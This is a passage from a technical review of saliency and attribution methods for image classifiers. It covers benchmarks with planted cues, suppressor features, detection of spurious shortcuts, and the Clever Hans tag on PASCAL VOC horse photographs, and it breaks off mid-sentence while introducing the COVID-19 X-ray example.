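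*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SMERF, an image benchmark in which some labels depend on a combination of objects. Its motivating example is a network that detects a baseball bat by looking for a glove, but only if there is a person in the picture. The images are 64 by 64 pixels and can contain the letter A or B and either or both of two boxes, which gives 12 groups of images. Under the two simple rules, the label depends on one object, either the first box or the letter. The five complex rules involve several objects. In one, the boxes determine the label if the first box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise.

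Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule and checked its accuracy in every group. Accuracy was 100 per cent for the simple rules and at least 90 per cent for the complex ones, so the networks' answers followed the rules closely. They then measured the share of each attribution map that fell on the relevant objects, and counted a share above half as a success.

| Methods | Simple rules, average share | Complex rules, average share |
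|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Barely reaches 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Above 0.5 | Falls further |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Deconvolution | Below 0.5 | Still low |

The averages hide the methods' worst results. For both simple rules, one version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. For the complex rules, only LRP-ε did so, and only on one rule. Even under the simple rules, the share on the relevant object fell when irrelevant objects appeared beside it. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below one half in its worst group, even under the simple rules.

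Methods do worse on complex rules than on simple ones partly because of the answer key. Under the rule described above, most methods succeeded when only the second box was present, and all failed when the first box was present. The letter has no effect in images with the first box, but a method that compares such an image with a black one passes through images without that box, where the letter does matter. The letter may therefore receive credit in the same way as $x_3$.

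Thirteen of the 15 methods did worst on images with the first box, the letter B and no second box. The answer key for these images contains only the first box. If the absence of the second box helped determine the label, the key marks no pixels for that part of the reason. The boxes appear in random places, so the joint effective region would be nearly the whole image.

Kim and colleagues also compared the integrated gradients maps for all seven networks, which doesn't depend on the key. Nearly every object was highlighted in every map. In one image, the first box looked the most important even for two networks whose rules did not involve it. An engineer could not have worked out from these maps which rule a network followed.

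### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* combines rules of varying difficulty with suppressors. Its images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are made of four blocks. It uses four labelling rules and three backgrounds: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so pixels beside a shape become suppressors. The signal weight in the table is the share of the image that comes from the shape rather than the background.

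| Rule | How the shapes determine the class | Signal weight, smoothed noise | Accuracy of the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left, or L at bottom right | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | The same places, but the shape weakens the background instead of adding to it | 0.04 | 98.5% |
| Rotation | T or L, anywhere and turned any way | 0.375 | 100% |
| XOR | Both shapes always present; class depends on whether both are light or both dark, or one of each | 0.1 | 100% |

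The benchmark compares 16 attribution methods with four controls that ignore the network: two edge filters, a random map and the image itself. No method was best in every test. On smoothed noise, where most scores were lower, a Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the methods under the rotation and XOR rules.

That comparison is less damning for the rotation rule, because the designers had to make the shapes very visible before the networks could learn them, and a sharp T on a smooth background is an ideal target for an edge filter. The maps for the rotation rule also differed greatly between two types of network, although both types were at least 99.5 per cent accurate on smoothed noise.

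PatternNet (a version of Pattern for deep networks) and PatternAttribution did best under the XOR rule but did poorly under the rotation rule. They learn typical patterns from the training data, which helps when both shapes are always in the same places.

For the XOR rule, the tester should require some attribution on each shape in addition to measuring mass accuracy. An accurate network must use both shapes, but a map that highlights only the T would still have a mass accuracy of 1.

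### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to remove suppressors from the explanations of non-linear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the network near one input, such as LIME's. It then replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the approximation's output $\tilde y$, calculated over training examples close to that input:

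$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few examples. This is the Pattern method applied to a neighbourhood instead of the whole dataset. Staying local makes XOR manageable because the effect of one feature has a consistent direction as long as the other feature keeps its sign.

Their worked example has two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, noise $d$, and three features:

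$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient of this product is $(1, 2, 1)$, which makes the suppressor look as important as $x_1$. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, PatternLocal gives scores in the ratio $1 : 2 : 0$.

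Their derivation assumes that the features vary together near the input exactly as they do in the whole dataset. This is true only if the neighbourhood is wide. If all three sources have variance 1 and the neighbourhood is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the ratio is $7 : 11 : 2$, so PatternLocal shrinks the suppressor's score without removing it. A narrower neighbourhood describes the network's local behaviour better but leaves more of the suppressor's score in place.

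On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods under the XOR and rotation rules. For rotation on smoothed noise, it still beat them but did no better than the edge filters. In a further XOR test, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed steady, which is good evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressors.

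The comparison gave PatternLocal an advantage, however, because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several methods had none. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned these settings to match the true masks on separate validation images.

The results on the brain scans with artificial lesions were much weaker. The first two columns of numbers use the whole map, and the last two keep only attributions above 90% of the maximum. Distance is the earth mover's distance, where lower is better.

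| Method | Distance | Share on lesions | Distance, top only | Share on lesions, top only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.03 | 0.102 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.03 | 0.196 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.46 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.45 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.04 | 0.185 | 0.00 |

PatternLocal leads in only one column. Gjølbye and colleagues prefer the results with the cut-off, and note that the gradient methods' shares varied enormously from scan to scan. PatternLocal also did worse partly because it had to score whole patches of the scan, which did not line up with the lesions. But these figures do not support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

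### Absence

The second feature in XOR at $(1, 0)$ scored zero because it was absent from both the input and the baseline. The same thing happens in images, as with the bird networks that predicted "negative" when there was no watermark. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study the general problem in *What is Missing?*. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of something if adding it to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

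One planted-signal test used small images with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels on black. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and a network learned to separate the two classes. Its output for "no green pixel" averaged 0.22 on images without one, and inserting a green pixel lowered the average to −0.11. Yet integrated gradients, applied to this output on images without a green pixel, highlighted only the other coloured pixels. Those pixels did raise the output, but they were equally common in both classes.

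The missing green pixel could have been anywhere, so giving it a location in the answer key would not help. Hesse and colleagues instead changed the image, calculating attributions for the "no green pixel" output on images that contained a green pixel. The pixel received a clear negative score. The same approach worked on photographs of skin lesions, where they had planted a coloured patch on every benign training example. In a benign image with a patch, the attributions for the "malignant" output were negative on the patch.

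The drawback of this solution is that, with 1,000 classes, there are very many possible pairs of image and output, and negative scores are common anyway. On a network trained on ImageNet, images chosen for their inhibiting patches had a total negative attribution of 178 on average, compared with 112 for random images.

Hesse and colleagues also found that 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in that network's last layer encoded some absence. Their definition is broad, so this mainly shows that nearly every channel has something that lowers its activation. In a stricter test of the effect on predictions, they pasted inhibiting patches into the borders of correctly classified photographs while preventing any activation from rising. This changed 8.2 per cent of the predictions, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches.

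### Hue, blur and texture

When a hue shift covers a whole photograph, the joint effective region is the entire image, so even a random map has a mass accuracy of 1. The same is true of the re-saved JPEGs mentioned earlier. Zhou and colleagues could score attributions to hue only because they confined the shift to a vertical stripe.

Even a perfect map would not identify the property a network measures. Suppose one network measures average brightness and another measures how much bluer than red the image is on average. Every pixel matters equally to both. If the map keeps only the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels, as Simonyan and colleagues' did, each network's map has the same value at every pixel. Separate signed maps for each channel would distinguish these two networks, but not networks that measure different properties by using the same channels in similar ways.

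Blur is worse, because the correct map is misleading. A simple measure of sharpness adds up the squared differences between all pairs of neighbouring pixels. Away from the borders, its gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\sum_{\text{neighbours } q,\,r}(x_q - x_r)^2 = -2L_p$$

where $L_p$ is the output of the Laplace filter. A network that classified photographs by their sharpness could therefore have a gradient map identical in absolute terms to that of the edge filter, up to a constant factor. The map would trace the outlines of objects, and an engineer would probably conclude that the network recognised shapes. A tester who used the edge filter as a control would reject the map, although it correctly describes the network's sensitivity.

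### Answers in another format

An attribution map has one number per pixel, so nobody should expect it to state a rule. This is a reasonable defense of attribution methods for XOR, absence and hue, but not for their failures under SMERF's simple rules, where a single object determined the label and a map could have marked it.

An interaction score gives a number to a pair of features. For a zero baseline and the input $(1, 1)$, the simplest version is

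$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is $-2$ for XOR and $1$ for AND. Each XOR feature raises the output by 1 on its own, and the interaction takes 2 away. The Shapley value splits the $-2$ equally between the features, so both end up at zero. *Shapley Sets* similarly proposes giving interacting features a joint score, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ in its example would be credited together. Interaction scores still depend on the baseline. An image of 224 by 224 pixels also has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so the method needs larger units such as objects.

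A counterfactual image shows a change that would alter the prediction. If shifting only the hue changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the engineer can see that hue mattered. But Haufe and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may also change suppressors. Hesse and colleagues used their coloured pixels to test a counterfactual method that swaps patches between two images until the prediction changes. The method correctly picked out the green pixel. It did not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both, because each swap removes something from one image while adding something else. Inserting a green pixel and recording each output separately would have shown which.

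Concept-based methods such as TCAV, which had the best contrast score on Yang and Kim's composite images, can test for reliance on a blue tint or blurring, but only if the engineer thinks of the concept first and supplies examples.

Methods that automatically search for concepts avoid that requirement, but they usually look for whatever activates a neuron most, so they tend to miss absences. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this by pasting patches into photographs that strongly activated a channel of the VGG-19 network. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. The most activating patches raised it to 3.88, while the least activating ones lowered it to 0.94. A search limited to the most activating patches would not have found what suppressed the channel.

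## Finding a cue that the investigator does not know about

In most of the tests described so far, the tester knows the cue and applies the attribution method to inputs that contain it, like an engineer who already suspects the timestamp. An engineer who suspects nothing has a harder job, because they have to notice something odd in the maps, and the X-rays they happen to inspect may not have timestamps.

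### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues based their 2022 study on this difference. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they gave one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They trained five networks for each condition and used the spurious score described earlier to separate faulty networks, which relied on a cue, from normal ones.

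Let $E_f(x)$ be the attribution map for network $f$ and image $x$. The faulty network is $f_s$, the normal one is $f_n$, and $x_{+c}$ is the image with the cue added. $G$ is the expected map, with all the attribution on the cue, and $S$ is SSIM, the measure of visual similarity. The study has three main measures and one variant:

- The known-signal measure, $S(E_{f_s}(x_{+c}), G)$, is high if the map marks a cue that the network uses.
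- The cause-for-concern measure, $S(E_{f_s}(x), E_{f_n}(x))$, compares the two networks on clean images. If it is high, an engineer without any tagged images is unlikely to notice the fault.
- The false-alarm measure, $S(E_{f_n}(x_{+c}), E_{f_s}(x_{+c}))$, is high if the normal network's map looks like the faulty one's when the cue is present.
- The variant, $S(E_{f_n}(x_{+c}), G)$, is high if the map marks a cue that the network ignores.

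These are the results for the tag. Each cell lists hands, knees and dogs in that order.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 |
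| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| False alarm (variant) | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can confirm reliance on a visible cue. To do this, the engineer has to suspect the cue, use images that contain it, and explain the output for the class associated with it. The stripes gave similar results. For blur, the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so the methods missed the blur even when the tester knew about it.

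The top and bottom rows of the table weaken the favorable results for tags. On dogs, the gradient scored 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. The largest gap in the expected direction was 0.21, for integrated gradients on hands. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore have learned little about whether the network used it, which matches what Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

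SSIM is also poorly suited to comparing a map with a small target. If the tag covers a tiny part of the image, $G$ is blank almost everywhere, and a completely blank map would score close to 1. With blur, the expected region is the whole background, so a sparse map that scored well on the tag would score poorly. This may account for some of the difference between tags and blur. The appendix also lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, apparently for the same comparison that gives 0.13 to 0.21 elsewhere, and doesn't explain the conflict.

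The study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, the concept-based method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly.

Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's loss for one test image. When the test image was tagged and the network was faulty, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. To find the cue this way, an engineer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice the pattern. The faulty networks even scored better on a common quality check, because more of their top-ranked images came from the same class as the test image.

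Adebayo and colleagues also considered ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples they tried, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

### Ratings by 200 people

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on the same scale of 1 to 5 as in their 2020 study. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received a warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. A control condition showed predictions without explanations. These are the median ratings:

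| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When people had no warning, no explanation led them to conclusively reject the faulty network. Even after a warning, only TCAV brought their median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

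The explanations were still of some use to people who had not been warned. All three lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. Influence functions lowered the rating of the normal network just as much, so they may only have made people more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people rated the faulty network one point below the normal one.

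TCAV's apparent success with a warning depends on the rating chosen as the cutoff for rejecting a network. The warning lowered each network's median rating by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning did not widen the gap with SmoothGrad either. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, but they provide little evidence that the warning helped people tell the two networks apart.

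### How much two sound networks differ

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that a good attribution method would reveal the fault on clean images. Suppose a network predicts "pre-puberty" whenever it detects a tag and otherwise uses the bones as a normal network does. The two networks do the same thing on a clean X-ray, so a correct method would produce the same map for both. A high score would then be a reason to inspect different images rather than to distrust the method.

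The faulty networks in this experiment may also have behaved differently on clean images. Every pre-puberty X-ray in their training data had a tag, so they could identify that group without learning much about what bones look like at that age. If they misclassified clean X-rays from that group, an engineer could discover the problem from the predictions alone.

The scores also fit the paper's conclusion poorly. Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 on the cause-for-concern measure, so by this guide the faulty networks' maps looked quite unlike the normal ones. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, gave similar maps.

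A low score is useful to an engineer only if two normal networks would resemble each other more closely. The guide wrongly uses random images as its reference point, when it could have used the five normal networks trained for each dataset.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same type of network twice on chest X-rays, from different starting weights, and compared the maps. For SmoothGrad, the SSIM was 0.18 on images of collapsed lungs and 0.27 on images of pneumonia. The gradient and integrated gradients also stayed below 0.5 on both datasets. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of pixels, reached 0.64 and 0.84.

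SmoothGrad's scores of 0.33 to 0.41 for a faulty and a normal network are therefore no lower than one might expect from two normal networks. This comparison is rough because the studies used different images and networks. It supports the conclusion that an engineer would probably miss the fault, but for a different reason. The maps vary so much between training runs that a difference between two maps is not a warning sign.

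Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built this variation into their measure. They trained 12 sound ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. If $z$ is the map from the network under test and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the maps from the sound networks for the same image, the anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

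Here $d$ measures how different two images look to people. A score of 1 means the network differs from the sound ones as much as they differ from each other. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary test images and flagged a network if its average was higher than that of each of the 12 sound networks. A thirteenth sound network would be flagged by chance about one time in 13.

The table shows how many faulty networks each method flagged. The number cue is the class number, printed in the corner of 10 to 100 per cent of the training images. The backdoored networks respond to a trigger that an attacker planted. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

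| Method | Number cue | Backdoor | Blurred faces in training | One class missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Integrated gradients flagged every network trained with the number cue, even though the sample images did not contain it. Maps of clean images can therefore contain evidence of a cue. One of those networks was also much less accurate than normal on clean images, so an engineer could have suspected it without maps.

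Some of the failures in the table may not be due to flaws in the methods. A backdoored network is almost as accurate as a normal one on images without the trigger, and may process them in much the same way. For the networks trained without one of the 1,000 classes, the 50 sample images had only about a 5 per cent chance of including that class.

In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt used the anomaly score to pick out the inputs on which a network behaves unusually. On the backdoored networks, all four methods did this almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00. On the three networks whose training images only sometimes had the number cue, integrated gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85, while Grad-CAM was close to chance. An engineer who doesn't know what the cue is could use such a ranking to decide which images to inspect. However, they would need sound networks for comparison, and someone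 who can train those may have no reason to use the suspect one.

### Training a classifier to read the maps

A direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues appeared in November 2022. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human inspector with a classifier that sees one explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits is

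$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{sound}})$$

$P_{\text{faulty}}$ and $P_{\text{sound}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for their loss to give a good estimate of the divergence, so the researchers report accuracy instead, where guessing would score 0.5.

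They first tested the measures on artificial maps for a network that uses a stripe and one that doesn't. On the cause-for-concern measure, ideal maps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996, so the measure could not separate a perfect method from a useless one. The new score was 0.82 for ideal maps and 0.51 for noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM below 0.001 for two random images, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. Comparing SSIM values across studies also needs care because SSIM contains constants that push the score for very faint maps towards 1.

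For the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues used two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and the table gives its accuracy on the remaining 30 of each. Influential examples are training images that strongly affected a prediction, and concept extraction reads simple properties from the network's internal activity.

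| Dataset and cue | Integrated gradients, all images | Integrated gradients, clean images of the cue's class | Integrated gradients, clean images of other classes | Influential examples, all images | Concept extraction, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
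| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All three types of explanation contained some information about the fault, and the maps on 3dshapes revealed it almost every time, even for clean images. Cardozo and colleagues add that a person would see nothing suspicious in many of these maps, so their result is compatible with the ratings by 200 people.

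The most surprising result is that the classifier was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time for clean 3dshapes images of other classes. In the artificial test, ideal maps gave an accuracy of only 49 per cent for these images, because neither network had a cue to respond to. The real maps must therefore differ in some other way. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut changes how a network extracts features for unrelated classes. The classifier might also have detected a side effect of training, such as a difference in the typical size of the gradients.

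For each cue, the classifier also learned from labelled maps of 70 networks with exactly that fault. An engineer who could produce those maps would already know what to look for, so the cue was not unknown in the ordinary sense. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would be closer to the real task.

### Cues in chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with networks that detect an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0 and 100 per cent of the positive X-rays. Their first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that rank among the top 10 per cent of the map, so a random map would score about 0.1. Their second measure compares the maps for the same X-ray with and without the cue. The two maps should differ if the cue changes the prediction.

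Sun and colleagues compared Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual method and Attri-Net, the classifier that produces its own explanations. SHAP and Attri-Net did best, and they recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the bright lines, probably because its image patches could cover a small tag completely but did not fit long, thin lines.

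The test used only X-rays on which adding or removing the cue changed the prediction, which establishes reliance for each image and not just on average. But this selection creates a problem for the networks trained without the cue, for which Sun and colleagues expected a sensitivity of 0. If adding a tag changes such a network's prediction, the network is responding to the tag, and a correct map could highlight it. So although guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the cue, this may be less of a failure than it appears.

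The results are more about confirming a known cue than discovering an unknown one. The researchers knew where the cue was and examined images that contained it. They did not ask people to find it, and they suggest such a study as future work.

### Pooling many explanations

An investigator may dismiss a highlighted corner as noise in one attribution map, but is less likely to do so when it stands out in hundreds. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes adding up the attribution in each region over a dataset, ranking the regions, and testing how the rankings correlate across three models. The user does not have to mark suspected shortcuts in advance. The cue must still stay in roughly the same place, because the attribution for a watermark in random positions would be spread over many regions.

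Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, avoid this limit by pooling descriptions instead of positions. They trained classifiers on recordings in which, for instance, applause always came with laughter. They silenced short pieces of each recording to find the ones that most affected the output, and six audio-language models described those pieces. A language model then combined the descriptions from 30 clips per class into recurring concepts. The researchers kept a concept if at least three audio-language models supported it.

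Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse on recordings without the accompanying sound, which the researchers took as evidence of a shortcut. Three of the four shortcuts were clear from the concepts: laughter for the applause classifier, male speech for the car classifier, and speaking for the liquid classifier. For birds recorded in wind, the method produced only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier recognised dogs without relying on the clocks in the same recordings, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

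Bolaños and colleagues stress that their method found no shortcut concepts for classifiers trained on clean recordings. This is weak evidence, because the clips used to explain those classifiers did not contain the accompanying sounds. The dog classifier is a better control, since its recordings did contain clocks, but it is only one case. The method also could not have found laughter in a collection of clips that contained none.

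### Cues that are missing from the data

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that no attribution map can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the engineer's images, because a map can only highlight what is in the input. They planted 12 triggers in an image network, including a smiley-face patch, the texture of elephant skin and the presence of a fork. Even on images that contained a patch, most of the 16 attribution methods they tested struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it.

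The alternative is to generate images that push the network towards a chosen output and see what the images have in common. Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods with 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best methods did much better than chance, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the texture triggers. Real faults could be harder to find, because planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects and an engineer has no list of eight options.

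*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a search run by a language model that can generate and edit images. This agent guesses what a network relies on, tests the guess on new images, and tries again if the outputs do not match its prediction. The benchmark has 130 models with built-in preferences, such as a bird detector that responds fully only to birds on a beach. When the preference was strong, a second language model judged the agent's descriptions closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

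The agent did less well when the preference was unusual, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit its guesses. The agent may therefore miss a cue such as a timestamp that predicts cancer. When either of two cues was enough for a model, the agent found both in only one of five cases, probably because it stopped searching after the first. It found both in four of five cases when the model needed both.

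## Shortcuts found in real datasets

Researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" if it gets the right answers from a cue that has nothing to do with the task. The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts that the horse was responding to unintentional changes in its handler's posture and expression. Real datasets contain cues like this that nobody planted. The ground truth is then unknown, so when an attribution method highlights a suspicious feature, an investigator still has to show that the model uses it.

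### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test for years, contains 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers on it in *Analyzing Classifiers*. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patterns across the picture and feeds the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep network already trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 80.5 and 81.6 per cent.

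The deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. The average Fisher vector map over many horse pictures was also bright in that corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the effects of removing and adding the tag. Erasing it from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the deep network's output. Adding it to a picture of a Ferrari on a meadow changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse". The meadow may also have contributed to the "horse" label, but it was in both versions, so the tag caused the change. Across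 the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones.

The map drew attention to a corner that nobody had thought to check. It could not show what role the tag played. Haufe and colleagues point out that attribution methods do not distinguish a misleading cue from a suppressor. Counting the tags showed that they correlated with the label, and editing them showed that the classifier relied on them.

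### Sorting the maps by computer

Looking through thousands of maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group similar ones. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size such as 20 by 20 cells, and links each map to its nearest neighbours. Let $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The groups show up in the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, because for any vector $v$

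$$v^{\top} L v = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if $v$ has the same value at both ends of every link. $L$ therefore has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps with no links to the rest. In real data the groups are rarely completely separate, so the investigator looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ that works the same way.

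For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" stood out most among the 20 classes. The maps for this class fell into four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Neither the photographs nor the deep network's maps separated in this way, so the groups reflected more than how the pictures looked.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag when they ran this analysis, so a better test of SpRAy is a fault they had missed when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by hand. To make pictures square for the deep network, the software filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, the strips were usually plain blue. SpRAy isolated a group of aeroplane maps that highlighted these strips.

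To confirm this, the researchers filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, but this is weak evidence because noise is an unusual input. Plain sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score for pictures of other objects, which suggests that the network treated an empty border as a sign of an aeroplane. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides.

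SpRAy still needs a person to interpret each group. It also compares maps cell by cell, so a tag that appeared in random positions would be harder to find.

### Whether the tag lit up because it was prominent

In 2026, Clark and colleagues challenged the usual reading of the horse maps with the watermark experiment described earlier. In that experiment, LRP and other methods highlighted watermarks whether or not they were informative. They ran LRP with the parameters from the horse study, so LRP might have highlighted a bright tag in the corner of a horse image even for a classifier that ignored the tag.

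The deep network's map is some evidence against this explanation, because it did not highlight the tag in the same photograph. The tag's prominence was evidently not always enough to get it highlighted. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. However, the deep network's rule was a version of LRP-αβ, which also highlighted uninformative watermarks in the 2026 experiment.

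The results of the edits do not depend on the maps or on why the corner was bright. Erasing the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's output, and so did adding it to the Ferrari. The 2026 result weakens the case for trusting an LRP map without such a test, but it does not cast doubt on the classifier's reliance on the tag.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were often trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to see what it had learned. Their 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as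 the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

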